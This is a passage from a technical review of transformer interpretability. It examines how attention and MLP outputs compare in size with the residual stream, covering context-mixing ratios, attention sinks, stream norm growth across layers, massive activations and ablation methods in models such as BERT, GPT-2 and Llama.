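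The two measures can also agree on where a model attends. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) compared prompts containing a random walk with and without 16 worked examples after it. Adding the examples increased the random walk's share of both the attention weights and the weighted norms, especially in the middle and later layers. Weights are therefore often a fair approximation for comparing ordinary tokens, though they work poorly for special markers.

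### The context-mixing ratio

A long weighted value output may still be short compared with the vector it is added to. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) therefore extended the measure to the whole attention step. BERT normalizes after each addition, so this step computes LN(a_i + x_i), where a_i is the attention layer's contribution at position i, x_i is the vector already there, and LN is layer normalization.

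They first split a_i into c_i, the sum of the weighted value outputs from all other tokens, and s_i, the weighted value output of the token itself. The vector x_i also comes from the token itself, so they add it to s_i. This leaves a contextual part, c_i, and a preserved part, s_i + x_i.

Normalization then acts on the sum of the two parts, y = c_i + s_i + x_i. It subtracts the mean of y's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies by learned gains. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can apply the same operation to each part, as long as one divides both by the standard deviation of the whole sum. Writing g for this operation, the context-mixing ratio is

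r_i = ‖g(c_i)‖ / (‖g(c_i)‖ + ‖g(s_i + x_i)‖).

The split is exact, apart from a constant offset that belongs to neither part. Abnar and Zuidema assumed in 2020 that the attention layer and the existing vector contribute equally, which makes the ratio about 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues compared this assumption with their measurements for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a retrained variant of BERT.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
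|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted value outputs | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with an equal share for the existing vector | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted value outputs and the actual existing vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same after normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

These figures are averages over tokens and layers. Individual values for BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. Across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, the average was 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the low ratio isn't specific to one training run. Models with fewer layers mix more per layer. The average was 37.3% in a two-layer BERT and 14.9% in one with 24 layers.

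The ratio tends to fall with depth. Its rank correlation with layer number was −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the ratio was 15–20% for tokens overall but 19–30% at masked positions, where the model must predict the missing word from its surroundings.

A ratio of 18.8% means that the contextual part is about 23% as long as the preserved part. If the two were perpendicular, the contextual part would account for about 5% of the squared length of their sum. But the ratio describes a single layer, and the "preserved" vector already contains context that earlier layers added. As a rough illustration, if every layer preserved 81% and these shares multiplied, 8% of the original would remain after 12 layers. Norms don't combine this simply, but a low ratio in each layer is compatible with a final vector that depends heavily on context.

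Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why attention's contribution is so small. Heads put much of their weight on tokens with short value outputs, and the matrices W_V and W_O tend to shrink their input. They estimated the second effect by combining the matrices of all heads into one map and calculating how much it changes the length of a random vector. On average, the map multiplied lengths by 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large. In RoBERTa-base it multiplied them by 1.30, although that model has a lower mixing ratio than BERT-base. The matrices therefore can't fully explain why attention's contribution is small, and much of the reason must be the attention weights and the cancellation between tokens.

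These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to current chat models, whose ratios could be higher or lower than BERT's. BERT rescales its stream after every addition, while a pre-norm model adds to an unscaled sum that can keep growing. At most positions, BERT's input already contains the right word, so the model mainly has to preserve it. A decoder has to predict an unseen token at every position, which makes its task more like BERT's at masked positions, where the ratio was higher. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derived the same kind of decomposition for Llama and Qwen, including their RMSNorm, so the approach works for these models too.

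### What MLPs do to the mixture

An MLP's input is already a mixture of tokens, so the MLP can strengthen some parts of the mixture and weaken others. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) extends their earlier method to measure this. This is hard because an MLP applies a nonlinear function f to the sum of all tokens' parts, and f of a sum generally doesn't equal the sum of f applied to each part.

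They divided up the result with integrated gradients, a method that raises all the parts together from zero to their actual values and credits each one for the change it causes along the way. Here, it splits each neuron's output in proportion to the tokens' shares of its input, so the credits always add up to the actual output. For example, if two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron that passes positive numbers through unchanged, the neuron receives and outputs 2, and the method credits the tokens with 3 and −1.

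For each layer, the researchers computed how much every token contributed to every position, before and after the MLP. They measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two sets of contributions. Averaged over the layers, the change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. The MLP often strengthened links between pieces of one word or parts of a set phrase, such as "soap" and "opera".

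Most of this change disappeared once the researchers included the next two steps, residual addition and normalization. In most layers the existing vector was more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding them restored much of the earlier pattern. Normalization then weakened the change further. The MLPs' effect on the mixture depended on a few dimensions with unusually large outputs, and those dimensions tended to have small normalization gains. When the researchers ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest gains, the MLP's effect fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

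These experiments included two decoder-only models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, with similar results in both, but each has only about 120 million parameters. A rank correlation also measures only the relative order of the tokens' contributions, so it would hardly change if an MLP added a strong push toward "Rome" without reordering them. The finding suggests that MLPs don't usually change which tokens matter most to a vector within a layer, but it doesn't show how much stored knowledge they add.

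### Attention sinks as a way to add almost nothing

In decoder-only models, many heads give a large share of their weight to the first token, even if it has little meaning, and such a token is called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that on ordinary text, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B and 77% of those in GPT-2 XL gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

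Because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, it can't be switched off by lowering all of them. It can still output almost nothing if most of its weight is on a token with a small value output.

Measurements of sink tokens fit this explanation, whichever norm the researchers used. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's raw value vector in Llama-3-8B is much shorter than those of the other tokens on average. In Llama-2-7B-chat, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe found that the raw value vectors of two sink tokens were close to zero in most heads of layers 3–31. Guo, Pai and colleagues measured value outputs after W_O in Llama-3.1-8B and found that, averaged over all layers and heads, the sink's were much shorter than other tokens'. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in DeepSeek-14B that become sinks partway through the model. Their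 value norms are ordinary up to layer 22, then fall to about the first token's level.

The same tokens have exceptionally long vectors in the residual stream because a few of their entries are enormous. This doesn't make their value outputs long, because each layer normalizes the vector before applying W_V, and W_V can map the normalized vector to a short one.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove that under certain conditions a small attention output requires a large weight on a low-norm token. Suppose one token's value vector has a norm of at most c₀, while the vectors of all the others extend at least c₁ along some shared direction. If the low-norm token has weight p, the total along that direction is at least (1 − p)c₁ − p·c₀. For the output's norm to stay below δ, this total must be no larger than δ, which gives

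p ≥ (c₁ − δ) / (c₀ + c₁).

With c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 1 and δ = 0.2, the low-norm token needs at least 73% of the weight. A head could also produce a small output by averaging vectors that point in opposite directions, but the lemma covers cases where they can't cancel this way.

Experiments that give heads another way to contribute nothing also support the explanation. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with attention weights that don't have to sum to 1, and no sinks appeared. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that can shut off a head's output, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in models of about 1 million parameters, which may be too small to show it.

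If sinks add almost nothing, deleting their values should do little harm. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head caused only a negligible drop in performance. By contrast, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that even a short value vector adds a similar offset to most tokens, because they attend strongly to the sink, and that strengthening the outputs along that direction improved performance. The two results are compatible, because a benefit from a stronger offset doesn't show that the model depended on the original one.

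Some sinks have long value vectors. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe found heads in the last layer where one sink token's value vector was much longer than those of other tokens, although the attention weight on that token was low. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a sink with both a large weight and a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. A head that puts a large weight on the first token is therefore not necessarily idle.

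A head can also be inactive on one kind of text and active on another. Guo, Pai and colleagues found a head in Llama-2-7B that attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia articles but becomes active on GitHub code. Averaging its output over both would make it look moderately small on each. A small output from an inactive head doesn't cause context to be lost as long as another head carries the relevant information.

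### How averaging shrinks a head's output

Spreading attention over many tokens is another way to produce a small output. Suppose a head gives equal weights of 1/n to n tokens, whose value outputs u₁, …, u_n all have norm c. The squared norm of the head output is

‖(u₁ + … + u_n)/n‖² = (1/n²) · (Σ_j ‖u_j‖² + Σ_{j≠k} u_j · u_k).

The first sum is nc². If the directions are random and independent, the dot products in the second sum average to zero. The squared norm is then about c²/n, so the head output has a norm of about c/√n. With 100 tokens, the head output is about a tenth as long as a single value output.

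If all the value outputs point the same way, every dot product is c² and the norm stays at c. If the average cosine between pairs is ρ, the norm is c·√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ). With ρ = 0.25 and 100 tokens, the norm is about 0.51c, and adding more tokens can't bring it below 0.5c. Trained models probably fall between the two extremes, because tokens in one text share a topic and often an offset.

Unequal weights reduce the shrinkage. For independent directions, the norm is about c times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A head that gives one token a weight of 0.9 therefore keeps at least about 90% of the length, however many tokens share the remaining 0.1.

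As attention spreads over more tokens, a single token's contribution shrinks faster than the head's whole output. With equal weights on n tokens, "Paris" contributes a vector of length c/n, while the other tokens together contribute about c/√n. With 100 tokens, the signal from "Paris" is about a tenth as long as the noise from the others. The two are also harder to separate here than in the full stream, because a head's output lies in a subspace of at most 64 or 128 dimensions. Even for a perfectly aligned reader in 128 dimensions, the earlier formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only √128 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1. Context can therefore be hard to read from a head's output even before any MLP adds to the stream.

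### Attention outputs in long contexts

If a head's weights spread out as the prompt grows, its output should shrink. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) describes this spreading as a limit of softmax. Attention can pick out a small fraction of the context well, but its weights approach 1/L when the number of tokens it has to select grows with the context length L. *Spike No More* (2023) derives the variance of the attention layer's output for random parameters and equal weights. The variance is proportional to 1/L, so the output's typical size falls as 1/√L, as in the calculation above.

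Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured the effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B. They calculated the standard deviation of one component of the attention output, before multiplication by W_O, over 100 inputs of each length. With random tokens and no positional information, the standard deviation varied roughly inversely with the square root of the length, so four times as many tokens roughly halved it. With positions restored, and with real sentences, it still fell clearly.

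A standard deviation across inputs measures how much the vectors differ, not their norm, so it would be zero if every input produced the same long vector. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a head's output approaches a finite limit as the context grows, and that limit doesn't have to be zero. The differences between inputs can therefore shrink even when the head output stays long. The differences matter more here, because the model can't use the part that all inputs share to determine whether the story placed the Colosseum in Paris or Madrid. But the measurement covers only one layer, and heads in later layers may focus on a few relevant tokens and avoid most of the shrinkage.

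Li and colleagues also tested whether restoring the output's size would restore accuracy. They trained small one-layer models on inputs of at most 16 items, either to find the largest item in a set or to look up an entry in a dictionary, and then tested them on longer inputs. On the largest-item task, accuracy fell from 99.6% with 16 items to 44.2% with 4,096. Normalizing the output directly after attention, which keeps its size steadier, raised accuracy with 4,096 items to 49.2%. Sharpening the attention weights at test time raised it to 54.2% alone and to 58.9% when combined with normalization. On the dictionary task, normalization raised accuracy with 4,096 items from 38.7% to 44.1%, while sharpening alone made no difference.

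Rescaling recovered only a small part of the loss, as expected if the relevant item is already hard to distinguish within the head's output. The same limit should apply to Gemma 3's normalized attention outputs, because normalization can keep a diffuse head's contribution large but can't make the right token stand out from the others.

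## How attention and MLP outputs compare in size across layers

After an attention head adds its output to the residual stream, that vector keeps its length while the stream usually grows. A contextual signal can therefore lose most of its share of the stream before the model produces an answer. How much it loses depends on how fast the stream grows and in which directions later layers add to it.

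### How fast the stream grows

OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has 48 layers. On dozens of short prompts, the norm of its residual stream at ordinary tokens grows exponentially between layers 5 and 41, by about 4.5% per layer. Over all 48 layers, this rate would multiply the norm by 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3.

If a vector is added at the start and stays the same length, its length relative to the stream would therefore fall to about an eighth of its initial value. A vector added later loses less. For example, if a head in layer 24 adds a vector 40% as long as the stream, then after 24 more layers the stream is 1.045²⁴ ≈ 2.9 times as long, and the head's vector is about 14% as long as the stream.

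The norm of the residual stream grows at very different rates in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that over the layers it analyzes, the norm grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares five layers per model, leaving out the last ones, and finds factors of 3.1 for GPT-J, 3.7 for Pythia and 8.8 for Llama. The raw norms differ even more. At each of these layers, those of GPT-J and Pythia are about 5 to 20 times as large as Llama's. The same norm could be large in one model and small in another, so only relative contributions are comparable between models.

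In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the norm of the residual stream falls in the later layers, which can only happen if those layers partly cancel what is already in the stream.

### Why adding vectors makes the norm grow

The squared norm of a sum is

‖h + v‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · v + ‖v‖².

If v is perpendicular to h, the middle term is zero and the norm still grows. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the norm grows unless layers consistently write against the existing stream, which is unlikely by chance in a high-dimensional space. With n contributions of equal length, the norm grows as √n if they are perpendicular to each other and as n if they all point the same way.

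Neither of these is exponential, so for the norm to keep rising by 4.5% per layer, the contributions must get longer as the stream does. How long they must be depends on their direction relative to the stream. Let c be the length of a layer's total contribution divided by the length of the stream, and ρ the cosine of the angle between the two. The norm then grows by a factor of √(1 + 2cρ + c²). A growth rate of 4.5% requires c ≈ 0.30 if the contribution is perpendicular to the stream, c ≈ 0.08 if the cosine is 0.5, and c = 0.045 if the two are parallel. In GPT-2 XL, the stream grows much more than it would if contributions of the measured lengths were perpendicular to it, so the contributions must point partly along the stream.

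A contribution exactly parallel to the stream lengthens every part of it by the same factor, so the contextual part keeps its share. Only the part of a contribution that points in other directions dilutes what was there before. The figure of one eighth is therefore correct for a vector that no later layer strengthens, but may overstate the loss otherwise.

The growth in GPT-2 XL comes at least partly from the weights. The product of a head's matrices W_O and W_V gets larger with depth at about the same rate as the attention output. When random vectors of a fixed length replace the usual input to the MLPs, the MLP outputs are much longer than normal but still grow at about the normal rate between layers 30 and 43. None of the individual MLP weight matrices grows at that rate. The MLP outputs grow partly because more neurons are active in later layers, at least from layer 5 to about layer 20.

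Training may produce such weights because overshadowing old information is easier than deleting it. To remove a vector v, a layer would have to add −v at the right length, but its input is normalized and doesn't directly show how long v is. If v has length 10 and the layer writes a vector of length 6 in the opposite direction, 40% of v remains. If every layer instead writes slightly longer vectors than the one before, recent information dominates without any deletion. The models whose norm falls in later layers show that cancellation is possible, perhaps because the length of the stream is predictable enough there.

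### Why later layers may not keep up

Csordás and colleagues explain that, before training, the outputs of all attention layers and MLPs have the same expected length because each receives a normalized input. Later layers then change the stream's direction less because the stream is longer when it reaches them. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 would turn a stream of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 160 by less than 4 degrees.

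Training can compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most developers use weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step. Figliolia and Millidge add that a layer can match the length of the stream only on average, because normalization removes the differences in length between tokens from its input. The longer a token's stream is, the weaker the layer's relative contribution will be.

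McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested how weight decay affects the size of activations by resuming training from a checkpoint where activations were near their largest. The median size of the entries at the sink token kept rising without weight decay, but fell by 11% over the same period with it, even though the learning rate stayed constant. This supports the idea that weight decay limits the scale of the residual stream. However, the experiment measured changes during training at a special token, so it doesn't show that weight decay explains the differences between layers.

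These two tendencies have opposite effects on context. If contributions grow along with the stream, as they do through much of GPT-2 XL, late layers keep their influence and early signals become a smaller share of the stream. Late layers change the stream's direction less if their contributions grow more slowly than it does, so early layers' outputs last longer.

### The three ratios in Llama 3.1 70B

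Csordás and colleagues measured how well contributions keep up in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They used 10 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions written in words. For every layer, they averaged three ratios:

| What the ratio measures | Formula |
|---|---|
| Whole layer | ‖a + m‖ / ‖h‖ |
| Attention | ‖a‖ / ‖h‖ |
| MLP | ‖m‖ / ‖h + a‖ |

The first ratio isn't the sum of the other two, because the attention and MLP outputs can partly cancel.

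The stream grew rapidly, while the attention and MLP outputs grew more slowly. Relative contributions stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply near the middle, with attention dropping more than the MLPs. They rose again in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues plot the ratios as curves without listing values, so the paper shows how the contributions change with depth but gives no exact ratios.

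When *a* is short compared with *h*, the attention and MLP ratios have nearly the same denominator, so the steeper drop in the attention ratio means that attention outputs also became shorter relative to MLP outputs around the middle of the network. GPT-2 XL shows a similar pattern. Its MLP outputs are longer than its attention outputs throughout, and from about layer 30 the attention outputs become shorter relative to the stream. Csordás and colleagues report that Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also found that attention contributes somewhat less than the MLPs in later layers, but that the decline was gradual. The models Lad, Lee and colleagues studied had at most 6.9 billion parameters.

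Lad and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits the rise at the end. In the last of their four proposed stages, MLP outputs grow longer and neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become more common. On this view, much of what the late layers do is rule out candidate tokens. Vectors added this late go almost directly to the output, so later layers can do little to dilute or correct them. If some of these vectors raise the probability of a stored answer such as "Rome," their timing would give them an advantage over context fetched earlier, though the norms alone can't show whether any of them have that effect.

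### From erasing to strengthening

The cosine between each contribution and the stream changed at about the same depth as the ratios. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 70B it was near zero, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as the layer bringing in new information from neighboring tokens. It was then mostly positive for a phase. For the rest of the first half it was mostly negative, so the layers tended to erase part of what was in the stream. It became positive near the middle, and the second half mostly strengthened existing directions.

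Later layers could strengthen a contextual signal fetched in the first half, but the cosine between their contributions and the stream is a poor test of this. Suppose the contextual part is 10% as long as the stream and perpendicular to the rest of it. A contribution that points exactly along the contextual part would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the stream, while one that strengthens only the rest would have a cosine of more than 0.99. The cosine can therefore be large and positive even as the contextual part becomes a smaller share of the stream.

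*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) examines the same transition in 12 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, along with versions that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The test material ranged from everyday text to competition mathematics. They averaged the cosines for attention, the MLP and the whole layer, and recorded where the average changed from negative to positive. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, this happened between 56% and 75% of the way through the model. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter math model, at 43%. Neither larger size nor reasoning training much changed how far through the model the transition occurred, as a percentage of depth.

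The transition occurs later when measured by predictions. Hu and colleagues also applied the logit lens after every layer and found that its five most likely tokens began to overlap substantially with the model's final five only after 86–97% of the layers. Strengthening therefore starts well before the logit lens can decode the answer from the stream. Hu and colleagues call their numerical measures somewhat unstable.

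### Where other models differ

Csordás and colleagues found the same mid-depth drop in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. In Qwen 3, the relative contributions of the later layers were steadier in the 8B model and especially in the 14B model. The 32B model didn't follow the pattern at all. It used all of its layers, and the later ones contributed more than the early ones. Its cosines still changed in roughly the usual way, so a model can switch from erasing to strengthening without its contributions becoming smaller.

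Qwen 3 32B also appears to fetch context late. Its early layers made little use of what previous layers had computed at earlier tokens. The model began integrating information across tokens at around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer moved most of the information from earlier to later positions. Information that moves this late has fewer layers left that could dilute it before the output. Two models of similar size could therefore dilute information from the same prompt by different amounts.

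### What happens when one layer is skipped

To see whether small contributions matter less, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 70B. They ran a prompt normally and recorded the stream. Then they ran it again with layer s passing its input on unchanged, and compared what every later layer l contributed in the two runs:

‖(a_l + m_l) − (a′_l + m′_l)‖ / ‖a_l + m_l‖

The primes mark the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means layer l added exactly the same vector as it did without the skip, and a value of 1 means the change in that vector was as long as the original vector. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts to avoid missing layers that matter only rarely.

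Skipping a layer changed later layers' contributions considerably if it was in the first half of the model, but only a little if it was in the second half, even by this worst-case measure. Yet skipping a late layer changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. Late layers seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of each other.

A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens, so any effect had to travel through attention. Apart from a few layers near the top, the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens' computations, and it affected later predictions much less than the first half did. Late layers mainly adjust the prediction at the current token's position.

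Norm is therefore an unreliable measure of importance. In Llama 3.1 70B, contributions from late layers were small relative to the stream and had little effect on the layers after them, but skipping a late layer changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an early one. Ranking layers by relative contribution would underestimate the second half of the network. A contribution's direction also matters, as with the small vectors discussed earlier.

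Attention outputs may be short in the second half of the model simply because most of the copying from context is finished. Csordás and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at one prompt token with an uninformative average, separately for each layer. In arithmetic examples with Llama 3.1, replacing it at layers up to about the middle of the model changed the answer's probabilities, while replacing it later had little effect. By then, attention had apparently copied the necessary information to later positions. The context would be lost only if the copied signal became too weak afterward.

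These tests used only a few questions, and the Qwen 3 models continued to use earlier tokens for more of their depth. Arithmetic may also be a special case, since the numbers in a GSM8K word problem rarely contradict anything the model has learned. The Colosseum prompt does, so late layers could behave differently there.

### The "contextual" part of GPT-2 Medium

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) studied when a linear map could replace an MLP in GPT-2 Medium. To find out which information predicts this, Balogh split each MLP's input x into the token's embedding e and a "contextual" remainder, c = x − e. The embedding had a norm of about 3.1. The remainder had a norm of 6.3 in layer 1 and 9.7 in layer 23, and its cosine with the embedding was about −0.35. These measurements seem at first to show that context dominates the stream.

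The remainder is everything except the embedding, so by layer 23 it includes the outputs of all earlier attention layers and MLPs, whether or not those outputs depend on the prompt. An MLP that responds to "Colosseum" by adding the stored fact that it is in Rome increases the "contextual" norm. So does anything the model computes for the first token of a text, which has no preceding context. A ratio of 9.7 to 3.1 shows how much the model has added to the embedding, but it does not measure the balance between the prompt and stored knowledge.

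The numbers also don't appear to be lengths of the raw stream. Balogh describes the MLP inputs as vectors taken after layer normalization, which largely removes growth in the norm. The reported figures fit this description. From the two norms and the cosine, we can calculate the length of x:

‖x‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖c‖² + 2‖e‖‖c‖ × (−0.35)

This gives about 6.0 in layer 1 and 9.1 in layer 23, a 1.5-fold increase, compared with a 4.3-fold increase for the raw stream in GPT-2 small.

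Normalization can also make the cosine negative when the layers erase none of the token's embedding e, so a negative cosine doesn't establish Balogh's suggestion that context actively overwrites the token's identity. Suppose the layers add only vectors perpendicular to e, and normalization then halves the length of the sum. The result x contains 0.5e, so subtracting the full embedding leaves −0.5e in the remainder and makes the cosine negative. Some erasure may well occur, as the negative cosines in Llama suggest, but showing it would require comparing vectors on the same scale.

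### Massive activations and the first token

A few entries of the stream can be so large that they alone determine the norm. McClendon and colleagues cite a common definition of these massive activations as entries that exceed 100 in absolute value and are at least 1,000 times the median. They occur in a few fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token or at punctuation and other separators, and hardly change with the input.

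A single large entry can account for almost all of a vector's norm. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, all of size 0.1 except for one of size 300. The large entry raises the norm from 6.4 to about 300, and the other 4,095 entries account for less than 0.05% of the squared length. At a token with a vector like this, any measure of relative contribution mainly compares the contribution with that one entry.

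The largest entry and the norm are different measures. In an experiment by McClendon and colleagues, removing the most extreme entry changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%, because several other entries were also large. The ratio of the largest entry to the median can also rise during training while the largest entry shrinks, if the median falls faster. Claims about "activation size" are comparable only if they use the same measure.

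The first token is the most common source of distortion. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured its stream in two models, using a special marker that begins every text. In Llama-3.2-3B the norm was about 20 after the first layer, 594 by layer 5 and almost constant until layer 20, before it fell to 248 at the end. In the middle layers of both this model and Mistral-7B, it was around 14 times the typical norm at later tokens. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, recorded the largest such ratio at any layer for 16 models:

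| Model | Largest ratio of first-token norm to other tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | 3.4–5.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 |

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the ratio peaked at layer 2, where ordinary tokens still had short vectors. After that, the first token's norm stays nearly constant while the others grow, so Mistral's ratio of 203 at layer 2 is consistent with a ratio of 14 in later layers.

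Averaging over tokens can hide that growth. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. The first has a norm of 300 at every layer, and the norms of the other 99 grow from 1 to 8. The average norm rises from about 4.0 to 10.9, a factor of 2.7, even though the norm of every token but the first grew by a factor of 8. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average would grow by a factor of 6.4 in the same model. The growth figures for GPT-2 XL leave out the first token for this reason.

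The first token can also inflate a layer's average relative contribution. When its norm jumps from 20 to 594, the layers responsible must together add a vector at least 28 times as long as the token's residual stream vector was before. If one layer adds most of this, the first token alone raises that layer's average by up to about 0.3 in a 100-token prompt. A peak in an early layer may therefore reflect the creation of an attention sink rather than any change in ordinary tokens.

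Gahtan and colleagues tested how much such tokens affect effective depth, a measure of the whole model. It estimates how many distinct states the stream passes through, based on how similar the stream is at different layers. When they averaged each text's raw vectors, Gemma-3-12B was the only one of the 16 models whose states were more varied than a reference in which every layer adds something unrelated. When they scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, Gemma fell below the reference like the others. Its unusual result was therefore largely due to the lengths of a few tokens' vectors.

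### Cancellation, similarity and short embeddings

Adding up the lengths of contributions overstates how much reaches the end. If one layer adds (10, 0) and a later one adds (−9, 0), the lengths total 19, but only (1, 0) is left in the final sum. The negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B suggest that some such cancellation occurs. A large early attention output may therefore affect the next few layers and then be mostly cancelled, so its length when it is added doesn't measure how much of it remains at the end.

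One can measure what remains of each contribution by taking its dot product with the final vector and dividing by the final vector's squared norm. These shares add up to exactly 1, and a contribution that points against the final vector has a negative share. In the example, the shares are 10 and −9. Because the shares describe the final vector as a whole, a contribution with a share near zero can still determine whether the model predicts "Paris" or "Rome."

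A layer can add something new even when the states before and after it are similar. Csordás and colleagues found that neighboring states in Llama 3.1 70B had a cosine close to 1. Suppose the stream is the sum of 50 perpendicular vectors of equal length. Adding a fifty-first vector of the same length, perpendicular to the rest, gives a new sum whose cosine with the old one is √(50/51) ≈ 0.99. Gahtan and colleagues prove more generally that if every layer adds something unrelated to the rest, their measure of effective depth stays below 2, however many layers the model has. Most of the models they measured scored lower still, which they attribute mainly to layers adding similar vectors. They explicitly reject the conclusion that the layers are unused.

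Relative contributions are also hard to interpret in the first layer, where the denominator can be tiny. A very high value there may only reflect a short starting vector. In Mistral-7B, the embedding of the opening marker has a norm of 0.14, and after one layer the stream at that position has a norm of 6.0, so the layer's total contribution must be at least 42 times as long as the embedding. Csordás and colleagues cut off their plots of relative contributions at 1.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and the Qwen 3 models to keep the rest readable.

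### Differences in architecture

In GPT-J and Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input h, and the model adds both outputs to the stream at once. For these models, it makes more sense to divide both outputs by ‖h‖ than to divide the MLP's output by ‖h + a‖, because the MLP's input doesn't include a. The parallel layout also means that attention's output can't affect an MLP until the next layer, so the two may divide the work differently than they do in Llama.

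The position of the normalization steps matters even more. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares 16 models with several designs. Gemma 2 and GLM-4, like Gemma 3, normalize both the input and the output of every attention layer and MLP, while OLMo 2 normalizes only the output. In both designs, learned gains largely set the length of the contribution. If all the gains of an output normalization equal g, the contribution at every token has length g√d, where d is the model's width, whatever the layer has computed. For d = 4,096 and g = 0.1, the length is 6.4.

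In such a model, a strong stored association at "Colosseum" can't make the MLP add a longer vector there. It can only change the vector's direction, apart from small differences in length when the gains are unequal. A plot of contribution lengths therefore mostly shows how the gains vary with depth. According to *LayerRoPE*, the gains on MLP outputs rise almost steadily from layer to layer in Gemma 2 and GLM-4, while attention gains generally follow depth less clearly across the 16 models. According to Figliolia and Millidge, developers usually exempt these gains from weight decay, so training can lengthen late contributions without that penalty.

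OLMo 2's layers also read the stream without normalizing it first, so their input grows with the stream's norm. Much of the reasoning about dilution in pre-norm models depends on each layer receiving only the stream's direction, which isn't the case in OLMo 2. A contextual signal can become a smaller share of the stream without reaching the next layer any weaker in absolute terms, because no normalization step divides it by the growing total.

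## What happens when attention or MLP outputs are removed

Researchers can test whether later components use an attention or MLP output by removing it and running the rest of the model. The output's norm doesn't show this. If the prediction changes, something later depended on the output. The output may still have mattered if the prediction stays the same, because the rest of the model can compensate.

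### What to put in place of an output

Experimenters can replace a component's output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on an unrelated text, which is called resampling. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant vector that harms the model's predictions least.

Suppose an attention layer adds the same vector of length 10 to every token, plus a vector of length 2 that depends on the prompt. Zeroing the layer's output removes both vectors, while replacing it with its average removes only the shorter one, which is the only part that can carry context. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a similar real case. Removing all the identified parts of one attention layer's output except a nearly constant one lowered the probability of the correct next token only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the constant part essentially destroyed the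 prediction, probably because that part sets the typical size of activations. Zeroing this layer would therefore make the information it fetched look far more important than it was. In the previous layer, however, keeping only the constant part lowered the probability to below 0.001.

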